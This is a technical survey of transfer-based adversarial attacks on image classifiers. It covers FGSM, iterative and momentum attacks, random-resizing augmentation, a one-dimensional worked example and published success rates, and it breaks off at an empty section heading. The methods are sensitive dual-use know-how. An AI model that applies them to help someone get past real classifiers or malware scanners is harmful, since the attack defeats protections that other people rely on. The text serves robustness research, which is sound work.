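# Data augmentation for transferable adversarial images, and the limits of a single optimisation path

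## How an adversarial image made on one network is used against another

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A person comparing the altered image with the original notices little or no difference, but an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, may assign it to a different class with high confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, drew attention to an earlier finding that networks with different designs and different training data often misclassify the same altered image. Researchers call this transferability. It means that an attacker who cannot look inside a model may still be able to fool it, by making the altered image on another model and hoping that it also fools the target.

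An adversarial image made on one network often fails to fool another. Much research has tried to make such transfer more likely, and one of the most successful methods is augmentation, which means randomly resizing, shuffling or mixing the image while computing the alteration. The usual explanation is that augmentation keeps the alteration from overfitting to the model the attacker computes it on, much as augmented training data keeps a network from overfitting to its training set. A narrower claim is that augmentation does not go far enough, because all the random changes are still made around a single optimisation path. To judge either claim, readers need to know what the attacker computes and what "overfitting" could mean for an image.

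### What the attacker has, and what counts as success

Let x be the clean image, y its correct label and δ the perturbation added to x, so that the adversarial example is x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. A common budget is 16 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255 (many papers write 16/255), which is about 6% of the range. The classifier Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so δ consists of 268,203 numbers, each between −ε and ε.

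So small a budget suffices because that list is so long. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If each input value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. The effect therefore grows with n, while the budget stays the same however large the image is. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because its positive and negative contributions to the output cancel on average. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the common designs are close enough to linear for the same method to work. The direction of the perturbation therefore matters far more than its size, and anyone with full access to a network can compute a good direction.

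In a transfer attack, the attacker can see inside only one model, the surrogate, and wants to fool another, the target. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers whose insides the attacker cannot see. They rate attacks made without querying the target as the most challenging. Their example is malware that has to get past a victim's scanner that the sender cannot query. The attacker finishes the work on the surrogate, sends the result and gets no second attempt.

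An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular class, which is much harder. For untargeted attacks, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual definition of attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that a given model misclassifies. Experimenters generally start with images that the models classify correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successes. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives a different measure, the fooling rate, which is the fraction of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. The two measures nearly agree when an attack almost always fools its surrogate, but they can differ a good deal when it does not, as with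 the oldest fast attack.

### One step, many steps, and momentum

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss J, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of J with respect to the weights shows which way to adjust them. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise J. One forward and one backward pass through the surrogate yield ∇ₓJ(x, y), a list of slopes that shows, for each pixel value, whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. This pair of passes is one gradient evaluation, the natural unit for measuring how much computation an attack uses.

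Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest use of these slopes, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function replaces each positive slope with +1 and each negative slope with −1, and leaves zero unchanged. Almost every pixel value therefore moves by the full budget, however steep or shallow its slope. This requires one gradient evaluation. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no perturbation within the budget could do better.

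But the loss bends, and slopes measured at the clean image can be wrong by the time the pixels have moved by 16. The iterative version (I-FGSM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, takes small steps and measures the slopes afresh before each one:

δ₀ = 0

δₜ₊₁ = Clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x + δₜ, y)) )

Here t counts the steps, α is the step size, and Clip sets any entry outside the range from −ε to ε to the nearer end of that range. With T steps, a common choice is α = ε/T. For example, if ε = 16 and T = 10, each step is 1.6, and a pixel whose slope keeps the same sign at every step changes by exactly 16.

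Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total of past gradients, which gives the momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM):

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(x + δₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x + δₜ, y)‖₁

δₜ₊₁ = Clip( δₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The total g starts at zero. Dividing by ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of all the slopes, puts gradients from different steps on one scale, since their raw sizes vary a lot. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step. At μ = 0 the method is the same as I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 it adds up all the normalised gradients so far. When Dong and colleagues varied μ from 0 to 2, success against target models peaked at around 1, and later papers have mostly kept that value.

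The sequence δ₀, δ₁, …, δ_T is the attack's optimisation path, or trajectory. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) uses "trajectory" for the successive images of a ten-step attack. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM contain no randomness and start from the clean image, so a second run with the same image, surrogate and settings follows the same path. Momentum adds no information from elsewhere in the budget, because every gradient in the running total comes from a point the path has already visited. The starting point can be changed, however. Projected gradient descent, a common variant of I-FGSM, begins at a random point within the budget. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) optimises the starting perturbation itself, on the ground that it "seeds the attack trajectory" and so determines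 which perturbations the attack explores.

### Better on the surrogate, worse on the target

The more careful search produces the better attack, at least on the surrogate. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used 5,000 images from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, that seven networks all classified correctly. They built adversarial examples on Inception-v3, the surrogate, with a budget of 15 and, for the iterative methods, about 18 steps of size 1. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent on the surrogate and on three other normally trained networks.

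| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| I-FGSM | 99.9 | 14.8 | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 27.5 |

Going from one step (FGSM) to many (I-FGSM) raised the attack's success rate by 35.3 percentage points on the surrogate but lowered it by 8.7 on Inception-v4. Xie and colleagues tested four surrogates, each against six other networks, three of which were adversarially trained (trained on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool). I-FGSM did worse than FGSM on the target network in all 24 pairings.

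These figures are history. The networks are old, and plain I-FGSM survives mainly as a baseline. The ordering has outlived them, though. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, which uses ResNet-50 as surrogate and a budget of 16/255, I-FGSM raised success on the surrogate from FGSM's 49.2% to 99.6% and lowered it on all seven other undefended models. Four of those were vision transformers, a later family of designs. On one of them, ViT, the rate fell from 11.9% to 7.5%. (FGSM in that benchmark fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, more often than it fooled its own surrogate, 54.6% against 49.2%, which shows how loosely a single step fits the model it comes from.)

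I-FGSM sometimes transfers better than FGSM. Dong and colleagues compared the two with a budget of 16 and ten steps for I-FGSM. From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, I-FGSM again had the lower success rate, 22.8% against 28.2%. But from Inception-v4 to Inception-v3 it had the higher rate, 35.8% against 32.7%, and from Inception-ResNet-v2 to Inception-v3 its lead was slightly larger. Xie and colleagues used nearly twice as many steps, which may be why they saw no such exceptions, though the images and budgets also differed.

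Both groups explain the pattern in terms of model fitting. FGSM "underfits" the surrogate because it relies on a straight-line approximation that fails over the full budget. I-FGSM follows the surrogate's slopes greedily, so it falls into poor local maxima and overfits. A local maximum is a perturbation that no small change improves on the surrogate, although better ones may exist elsewhere within the budget. Overfitting means raising the surrogate's loss through features that target models do not share. Dong and colleagues link local maxima to overfitting through the boundaries that networks draw between classes. In their account, these boundaries are similar across networks, which is why anything transfers at all, but near a given image one network may have a "hole", a small region where its answer changes and the answers of other networks do not. An iterative attack can easily end up in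 such a hole.

The literature tends to use "poor local maximum" both when a search gets stuck at a low point on the surrogate and when it reaches a high point there that works poorly on the target. These are different failures, and I-FGSM's is the second. It fools its surrogate 99.9% of the time, so the maxima it finds look excellent by the only measure available to the attacker, even though they are poor for the target.

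Momentum seems to help with whichever of the two is at work. In Xie and colleagues' results, it more than doubles I-FGSM's success rate on every target in the table without lowering it on the surrogate. Dong and colleagues measured the agreement between successive perturbations and found MI-FGSM's direction steadier, which in their view lets the path escape the pockets. They also offer a simpler interpretation, that the momentum image carries more perturbation in total. The budget limits the largest change to any single pixel value, but not how many values reach that limit. A path whose steps keep reversing leaves many pixels somewhere in the middle of their allowed range, while a steady path drives them to the edge. FGSM also moves nearly every pixel by the full ε. Part of its advantage over I-FGSM may therefore come from the larger total perturbation, so the comparison is weaker evidence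 of overfitting than it looks.

A more direct test is to measure success on the target as the attack runs. Dong and colleagues varied the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten and found that success on the target models declined gradually, whereas with momentum it stayed high. Later results on longer runs are mixed. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that MI-FGSM and two other attacks that accumulate gradients gain nothing from extra steps when the attacker uses several surrogates. Suya and colleagues found that most of the targeted attacks they ran did gain. The success rate of one, which combined momentum with the diverse-inputs attack, an early form of augmentation, rose from under 20% to nearly 80% with enough steps. On an adversarially trained target, however, they found that another attack's success peaked at about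 ten steps while the loss on the surrogates kept rising, which is the classic pattern of overfitting. That pattern appeared in one setting and not in the others, so whether more steps lead to more overfitting has to be tested for each attack and target.

Liu and colleagues, in their paper on data manifolds, later gave a geometrical version of this diagnosis. In their view, natural images lie near a thin, curved surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible pixel arrangements, and different networks tend to agree on class boundaries close to that surface. Gradient steps carry the image off the surface into regions where no natural image has constrained the networks, so their boundaries can differ there. The pockets described by Dong and colleagues should lie in these regions. The basic problem is still that the path ends at an image that fools only the surrogate.

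### The analogy with training

Dong and colleagues suggested at the end of their paper that finding an adversarial example resembles training a model, and that transferability resembles generalisation, a trained model's ability to handle data it has not been trained on. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) develops this analogy. The perturbed image corresponds to the weights, since it is what the procedure adjusts. The surrogate corresponds to the training data, and the target models to the test data. Methods that help a network generalise should therefore help an image transfer, and this has been a useful rule of thumb. For example, momentum is a better optimiser, and attacking several surrogates at once corresponds to collecting more training data.

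Augmentation fits in neatly. Suppose a random transformation R, such as a small resizing, leaves the surrogate's loss on ordinary images roughly unchanged. Then the surrogate with R placed in front of it is, for the attacker's purposes, another model that does the same job. Lin and colleagues call this model augmentation. An attacker who has one network can manufacture a crowd of slightly different ones and look for the perturbation that raises the average loss over all of them:

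maximise over δ: the average over R of J(R(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Gu and colleagues treat this formula as the common form of the whole family of augmentation attacks.

How far does the analogy carry? Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned it into mathematics for attacks that use N surrogates. Let L_E(δ) be the average loss over those N surrogates, and L_P(δ) the average over the whole population of models from which they come. The attacker can compute L_E and would like to maximise L_P. If δ* is the perturbation with the highest L_P within the budget, the transferability error of any other δ is the shortfall L_P(δ*) − L_P(δ). One can split it into three parts:

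[L_P(δ*) − L_E(δ*)] + [L_E(δ*) − L_E(δ)] + [L_E(δ) − L_P(δ)]

The outer brackets measure how badly the surrogates represent the population, once at the ideal perturbation and once at the one the attacker found. The middle bracket compares the two perturbations on the surrogates alone. If δ is the best perturbation that the surrogates allow, the middle bracket cannot be positive, so the error is at most twice the largest gap between L_P and L_E. Yao and colleagues build on this lemma, which has the same form as the standard bound on a trained model's generalisation error. They derive a fuller bound that tightens as N grows and as the surrogates become simpler and less dependent on one another. In experiments with 54 small networks, attacks that used more of them (up to 18 at once) succeeded more often against a separate ResNet-18.

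The split also separates overfitting, which belongs to the outer brackets, from a local maximum that is poor even on the surrogate, which belongs to the middle one. The lemma sets the middle bracket aside by assuming a perfect search, which ten sign steps do not provide. A success rate near 100% on the surrogate suggests that the search does not cause most of I-FGSM's trouble, although an image can be misclassified when its loss is far below the highest possible.

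The correspondence fails in several places, one of which Yao and colleagues point out themselves. Learning theory assumes that training examples are drawn independently. Surrogates are not independent, since people train them on the same few collections of photographs for the same task, and the proof needs special tools to handle the dependence. Transformed versions of a single surrogate must be even more dependent, as they share every weight. The number of surrogates is also a problem. Nobody would expect a network trained on one example to generalise, yet attacks in this literature usually use a single surrogate, and a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N guarantees little at N = 1.

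Perhaps the largest difference from training a network is the practical one of knowing when to stop. Someone training a network keeps some data back and stops when performance on it begins to fall. An attacker who cannot query the target has no such signal from it and can at best hold back a spare surrogate to test on. Loss on the surrogate used to make the image is a bad substitute. Suya and colleagues found that success on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, long before success on the target stopped rising, and they advise against using either surrogate loss or surrogate success to decide when to stop.

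### A worked example in one dimension

An example that uses invented curves and a single number δ in place of 268,203 illustrates how these things can differ. It shows what is possible but is not evidence of what real networks do.

Let δ range from −1 to 1. The surrogate's loss is the sum of two "tents", peaks with straight sides that drop to zero. The narrow tent has its centre at 0.2, a half-width of 0.25 and a height of 1. The broad tent has its centre at −0.6, a half-width of 0.6 and a height of 0.8. The target has only the broad tent, with height 1. In symbols:

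surrogate: S(δ) = max(0, 1 − |δ − 0.2| / 0.25) + 0.8 · max(0, 1 − |δ + 0.6| / 0.6)

target: V(δ) = max(0, 1 − |δ + 0.6| / 0.6)

The narrow tent represents a quirk of the surrogate, and the broad one represents a weakness that both models share. Plain ascent in very small steps from δ = 0 climbs the narrow tent and stops at δ = 0.2, where the surrogate loss is 1 and the target loss is 0. This is the highest point on the surrogate's entire curve, so the attack's failure on the target is due entirely to overfitting to the surrogate.

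Averaging S over the interval from δ − w to δ + w imitates augmentation with a random transformation that shifts the perturbation by up to w. The slope of this average is [S(δ + w) − S(δ − w)] / 2w, so ascent on it stops where S has the same height at both ends of the interval. With w = 0.25 and a start at 0, ascent stops at δ = 0.175, where S is 0.1 at both ends and the target loss is still 0. With w = 0.6, the average includes enough of the broad tent that ascent moves in the opposite direction. It stops at δ = −0.2625, partway up the broad tent's side, where the target loss is about 0.44.

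If w stays at 0.25 but the path starts at −0.2, it runs left to −0.6, the top of the broad tent, and the target loss is 1.

| Start | Half-width w of the average | End point | Surrogate loss there | Target loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.2625 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| −0.2 | 0.25 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The good result in the last row is due to the starting point, since plain ascent from −0.2 also reaches −0.6. In this example, averaging makes a successful start less likely. Without it, any start to the left of −0.05 leads to −0.6, but with w = 0.25 the start must be to the left of −0.1625. An attack starting from −0.1 would therefore succeed only without augmentation.

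An attacker who has made both runs with w = 0.25 must choose between the two resulting images without querying the target. The raw surrogate loss is 0.9 at δ = 0.175 and 0.8 at δ = −0.6, so an attacker who picks the higher raw loss sends the image that fails. The averaged loss is about 0.51 at 0.175 and 0.63 at −0.6, so picking the higher averaged loss gives the image that works. Averaging favours a flat maximum, a peak around which the loss stays high when δ changes a little. But if the narrow tent were 1.4 high instead of 1, the two starts would lead to nearly the same places as before, the averaged losses would be about 0.70 and 0.63, and the attacker would again send the image that fails.

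## Random resizing and padding, the first augmentation attack

Xie and colleagues were the first to use random transformations inside an iterative attack to improve transfer. They chose a mild transformation that enlarges the image by at most a tenth and places it at a random position in a slightly larger, padded frame. They also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing and padding gave the best transfer. They called this the diverse-inputs attack, which later papers shorten to DI-FGSM, DIM or DI.

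The two operations began as a defence. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie and co-workers put a random resizing layer and a random padding layer in front of an ordinary classifier, with no retraining. The classifier then receives a different arrangement of pixels from the one the perturbation was computed for. Combined with an adversarially trained model, this defence came second in a contest at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). An attacker can use the same layers by computing the perturbation through them.

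### One step of the attack

Suppose an attack on Inception-v3 has reached the perturbation δₜ. The current image x + δₜ measures 299 × 299 pixels. With probability 1 − p, the attacker passes it to the surrogate unchanged, as in I-FGSM. With probability p, the attacker first draws a whole number s from 299 to 329, resizes the image to s × s pixels, and places it at random in a frame of 330 × 330 pixels, with zeros around it:

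T(x; p) = pad(resize(x)) with probability p, and x otherwise

δₜ₊₁ = Clip( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(T(x + δₜ; p), y)) )

The surrogate's backward pass gives a slope for every pixel value in the 330 × 330 frame, but the attacker needs slopes for the 299 × 299 image. Resizing makes each new pixel a weighted average of a few old ones, and padding only moves pixels and adds constants. For any one draw, the transformation therefore has the form Ax + b, where x is the original image, A holds the weights and b the padding. If g is the list of slopes in the frame, the chain rule gives Aᵀg as the slopes for the original image. The slope for each original pixel is the sum of the slopes for the new pixels it contributed to, each multiplied by its weight in that new pixel. The slopes in the padded border drop out because the border doesn't depend on the original pixels.

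The attacker then applies the sign step and the clipping to the unresized image, so the budget still limits the change to that image. The attacker discards the transformed copy and draws a new one at the next step. With p = 0, the method is I-FGSM. To add momentum, the attacker normalises the gradient of the transformed image and adds it to the running total, as in MI-FGSM. With or without momentum, each step still needs only one gradient evaluation.

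An image of side s fits into the frame in (331 − s)² positions, which is 1,024 when s is 299 and 4 when s is 329. The 31 possible sizes together give 11,439 different transformed copies. Xie and colleagues set p to 0.5 and took about 18 steps, so a typical run uses about nine of these copies.

### The average loss, estimated from one draw

The update rule aims at the average loss over transformations R given earlier, with the unchanged image included. Writing E_R for the average over all random resizings and paddings, the attacker wants to

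maximise over δ: (1 − p) · J(x + δ, y) + p · E_R[ J(R(x + δ), y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Computing this average exactly would take thousands of gradient evaluations per step. A single draw gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the average's gradient.

The sign function makes this averaging slightly less accurate. Suppose nine draws in ten give a pixel a slope of 1 and the tenth gives it a slope of −20. The average slope is −1.1, so the pixel value should go down, yet nine steps in ten push it up. Momentum reduces the problem because it adds gradients from many steps, each with its own draw, before taking the sign. The running total is a rough average over transformations, though the gradients are taken at different points along the path. This may be part of why the two methods work well together.

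An earlier method used the same kind of average for a different purpose. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted to make objects that stay adversarial when the viewpoint, lighting or camera changes. Their method, Expectation over Transformation, maximises the expected log-probability of a chosen wrong class over a distribution of such changes, with a penalty for visible differences. For three-dimensional objects, they averaged the loss over 40 rendered poses at each step, at least eight of them new. They 3D-printed a turtle with a texture made this way, and Inception-v3 classified it as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

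Xie and colleagues list three differences between their method and that of Athalye and colleagues. Athalye and colleagues attacked a network they could inspect. They aimed for robustness to transformations and did not discuss overfitting. They also averaged over random transformations at each step, while the diverse-inputs attack draws only one. This last difference is one of degree, since an average over 40 samples is still only an estimate of the expectation. The difference in aim matters more. Athalye and colleagues tested transformed images on the network they had attacked, while Xie and colleagues tested untransformed images on other networks.

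*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether averaging over more draws also improves transfer, using targeted attacks from ResNet-50. The baseline combined diverse inputs with momentum and gradient smoothing, and ran for 400 steps. Using ten draws per step instead of one raised success from 74.9% to 76.9% on DenseNet-121, from 62.8% to 66.9% on VGG-16, and from 10.9% to 11.2% on Inception-v3. These gains are small for ten times as many gradient evaluations, so the noise from a single draw does not seem to be what limits the attack, at least in long runs with momentum.

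### The argument for resizing

Xie and colleagues reasoned by analogy with training that if augmented images keep a network from overfitting, they might also keep I-FGSM from overfitting its surrogate. They also noted from the defence literature that simple transformations often make adversarial images harmless. Object detection researchers call images like these hard examples, meaning ones that the current solution still gets wrong and that are therefore the most useful to learn from. Optimising on them should make the perturbation more robust.

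Xie and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why a perturbation that still works after resizing should also fool another network, but leave its validation to future work. They suggest that networks trained on the same photographs have decision boundaries with a similar structure. An image that stays adversarial under small transformations would then lie in a region of adversarial images near the boundary, which raises the chance that another network also misclassifies it.

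They tested diverse inputs against the top three defences from the 2017 contest, each of which alters incoming images in its own way. The attacks were made on eight networks at once, with ten steps, p = 0.4 and budgets between 4 and 16. Without momentum, diverse inputs raised success against the resize-and-pad defence from 35.6% to 58.4%. This gain was the largest of the three and the least surprising, since the attack used the same transformation as the defence. Against a defence that used JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming, success rose from 30.9% to 48.0%, but shifting and zooming closely resemble padding and resizing. The winning defence is the fairest test of the three because it cleans images with a denoising network instead. Success against it rose from 14.0% to 22.7%, so some of the benefit extends beyond the transformations used in the attack, though much of it may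 not.

In this test, the paper's headline result is an average success rate of 73.0% for diverse inputs with momentum, against 66.4% for the momentum attack that had won the contest. However, three of the six models in that average were among the eight surrogates. On the other three, which are defences, the lead is much larger, at 51.4% against 35.7%.

### One surrogate, then six

The earlier figures for I-FGSM and momentum came from a single-surrogate experiment on 5,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 15 out of 255. In the same experiment, diverse inputs raised the success rate of Inception-v3 examples against Inception-v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%. Momentum alone did about as well, at 36.6%, and the two together reached 63.9%. Success on the surrogate stayed at 99.9% throughout.

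Xie and colleagues describe momentum and diverse inputs as two completely different ways of reducing overfitting, and the measured success rates are roughly consistent with this. If each method multiplied the odds of success by its own factor, independently of the other, combining them would give success rates of 64.7% on Inception-v4, 60.7% on Inception-ResNet-v2 and 51.4% on ResNet-152. The measured rates were 63.9%, 59.4% and 47.9%. If both methods reduced overfitting in the same way, combining them would have given a much smaller gain over using either one alone.

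Adversarially trained networks were hard to fool. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, even the combined attack succeeded against the three such targets only 14.3%, 14.0% and 7.0% of the time. Against these targets, diverse inputs without momentum beat I-FGSM, but beat the one-step FGSM only when the surrogate was ResNet-152.

Random resizing also improves transfer without sign steps. Xie and colleagues added it to the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation rather than using up a fixed budget. With up to 250 iterations and 1,000 images, the transfer success rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 rose from 5.7% to 16.8%.

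To make the attacks stronger, they computed each perturbation on six of the seven networks at once, averaging the networks' outputs before the softmax, and tested it on the seventh. The table gives the success rate on the held-out network as a percentage.

| Held-out network | I-FGSM | Diverse inputs | Momentum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 43.7 | 69.9 | 71.4 | 80.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 36.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 80.6 |
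| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 33.3 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 80.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.4 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 70.9 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained (3 models) | 12.9 | 36.3 | 22.8 | 44.6 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained (4 models) | 15.1 | 35.0 | 26.1 | 44.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 8.8 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 39.4 |

Random resizing still helped a great deal when the attacker already had six real networks, so it is more than a cheap substitute for extra surrogates. On the adversarially trained targets it now clearly outdid momentum, which it had not done from a single surrogate. (Those targets were not entirely foreign. Whenever one of the three was held out, the other two stayed among the surrogates.)

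This time, with Inception-v3 held out, diverse inputs lowered success on the six surrogate networks from 96.6% with I-FGSM to 88.9%, but raised success on the held-out network by 26.2 points. A regulariser is expected to worsen results on the training data and improve them elsewhere, so this is the paper's best support for the analogy with training.

As Xie and colleagues raised the probability p from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded more often on held-out networks and less often on the surrogates. Most of the benefit came from the first small increase, which improved transfer significantly and reduced success on the surrogates only slightly. At p = 1 the attacker never computes a gradient on the image that will be sent, which explains the loss on the surrogates. Xie and colleagues recommend p = 1 when the target is unlike any known network, and a moderate value when the target may be a mixture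 of known and new ones.

Far stronger transformations have since surpassed these results. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the best one averages 91.2% over thirteen models, while diverse inputs with momentum averages 49.6%. But Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* that the original diverse inputs method outperforms similar later methods when all of them get fair settings.

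### More steps along the same path

If an iterative attack overfits because it follows one surrogate too far, more steps should eventually reduce transfer. Dong and colleagues had seen this with I-FGSM between one step and ten. Xie and colleagues varied the number of steps from 15 to 31, again with six surrogates, a step size of 1 and p = 0.5. With diverse inputs alone, success rose throughout this range, on the surrogates and on every held-out network. With momentum added, success also rose, except on adversarially trained held-out networks, where more steps did not help. Momentum's advantage shrank as the number of steps grew.

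With momentum, the attack kept improving on its surrogates, while its success on adversarially trained targets stalled but did not decline. The stall is consistent with momentum bringing back some overfitting along the path, but it does not establish that random resizing had cured that overfitting.

The first half has a more mundane alternative, which is that the rise may come partly from a larger total perturbation. With a budget of 15 and steps of 1, a pixel value can reach its limit in 15 steps only if its slope never changes sign. Random resizing presumably makes signs flip more often, so a short run leaves many pixels well inside their limits. In 31 steps, a pixel can take eight steps in the wrong direction and still reach its limit. Momentum keeps the signs steady and would need the extra steps less, which would also explain why its lead shrank.

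Another of Xie and colleagues' sweeps points the same way. They varied the step size and set the number of steps to ε/α, so that a pixel with a constant sign would just reach its limit every time. Smaller steps then meant more gradient evaluations and more random draws but no greater distance to travel. Transfer with diverse inputs alone hardly changed. (With momentum, smaller steps did improve it, so distance cannot be the whole story.)

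Thirty-one steps is a short run. *On Success and Simplicity* argues that the habit of attacking with few iterations has hidden how well simple targeted attacks can transfer. Qin and colleagues ran untargeted attacks for up to 400 steps of size 2, with a budget of 16 and 1,000 images. The table shows success on the target model in per cent, without momentum. The last row for each pair adds their own method, reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP). Before every step, RAP looks for the nearby point where the attack works worst on the surrogate and takes the gradient there, to steer towards a flat maximum.

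| Surrogate and target | Attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 | I-FGSM | 34.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| | Diverse inputs | 48.4 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| | Diverse inputs + RAP | 33.3 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | I-FGSM | 25.9 | 35.5 | 34.6 |
| | Diverse inputs | 46.0 | 60.5 | 57.7 |
| | Diverse inputs + RAP | 27.3 | 80.7 | 82.9 |

Plain I-FGSM also improved over the first 90 extra steps, so improvement with more steps is not specific to augmentation. After about 100 steps, transfer with diverse inputs levelled off in one direction and fell by nearly three points in the other. The perturbation budget and the surrogate did not cause this limit, because RAP used the same budget, surrogate and random resizing and found perturbations that transferred 13 to 25 points better.

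RAP needs nine gradient evaluations per step in this setting, but the extra computation does not explain the gap. On Inception-v3, RAP reached 78.8% after 100 steps (900 evaluations), while diverse inputs gained nothing between steps 300 and 400.

The diverse-inputs path therefore ends at a worse perturbation than it could. It is harder to say whether following a single path is to blame, because RAP also follows one but maximises the loss at the worst nearby point instead of the loss at the current point. A direct test would keep the diverse-inputs objective, run the attack several times from different starting points or with different random draws, and check whether the resulting perturbations fool different target models or succeed on different images. Xie and colleagues report no such comparison. Qin and colleagues ran every experiment with three random seeds but published only the averages,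 which cannot show whether the three runs succeeded on the same images.

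## Combined transformations and what a common benchmark shows

The diverse-inputs attack uses one mildly transformed copy of the image per step, enlarged by a tenth. Later attacks average gradients over several copies before each step and distort those copies far more.

Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, give a scheme that covers most of these attacks. At step t, the attacker draws m transformations R₁, …, Rₘ, computes all m gradients at the same perturbation δₜ, and averages them:

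ḡₜ = (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(Rᵢ(x + δₜ), y)

The average then replaces the single gradient in the MI-FGSM update. A run of T steps needs m · T gradient evaluations but updates the image only T times. With m = 1 and random resizing as the transformation, this is the diverse-inputs attack with momentum.

Averaging gradients before taking the sign removes much of the noise of a single draw. If the draws are independent, the random part of the average over m copies shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so ten copies cut it by about two-thirds. Momentum already averages over draws from successive steps, which is probably why Qin and colleagues gained so little from ten copies in runs of 400 steps. Most attacks in this literature run for ten steps, which gives momentum only ten draws to average.

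### Model augmentation with one set of weights

The usual justification for the extra copies is Lin and colleagues' model augmentation, which treats f∘R, the surrogate f applied after a loss-preserving transformation R, as an additional model.

Loss preservation rules out transformations that ruin the image, but it does not ensure that the transformed copy is informative. If R left the loss exactly unchanged on every image near x, including perturbed ones, J(R(x + δ), y) and J(x + δ, y) would be the same function of δ. Their gradients would then be the same, and the copy would add nothing. A useful transformation must therefore keep the loss low on the clean image but change the gradient at the perturbed one.

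A deeper weakness is that all these classifiers share one set of weights. In *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) split the surrogate into its early layers h and the remaining layers g. Each augmented model is then g∘h∘R. Since g and h are fixed, the models differ only in how h encodes the transformed image. Two transformed copies of an image that look different to a person may produce nearly the same early response, and so nearly the same gradient. Averaging over R also can't remove a quirk of the surrogate that persists under every R.

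Guo, Liu and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, try to put the idea on a firmer footing. They define the distance between two classifiers as the difference between their average losses:

d(h₁, h₂) = |F(h₁) − F(h₂)|, where F(h) is the average loss of h over the distribution of images

A distance that compares models only by their average loss is too coarse to show that sampling models near the surrogate will help an attacker. Surrogate and target both have low average loss, so the target does lie near the surrogate. But two classifiers with the same average loss are at distance zero even if they fail on different images for different reasons, so the models the attacker samples may not resemble the target.

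In practice, the shared weights do less harm than might be expected. Wang and colleagues also attacked four real convolutional networks at once, using momentum and no augmentation, and fooled the transformers ViT and Swin 32.2% and 65.3% of the time. An attack that shuffles image blocks, using only ResNet-50, fooled them 54.3% and 84.7% of the time. Shuffled copies therefore improved transfer to these transformers more than adding three convolutional networks did. But against NRP, a defence that cleans the image with a trained network, attacking the four real networks succeeded 93.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for shuffling.

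### From blurred gradients to shuffled blocks

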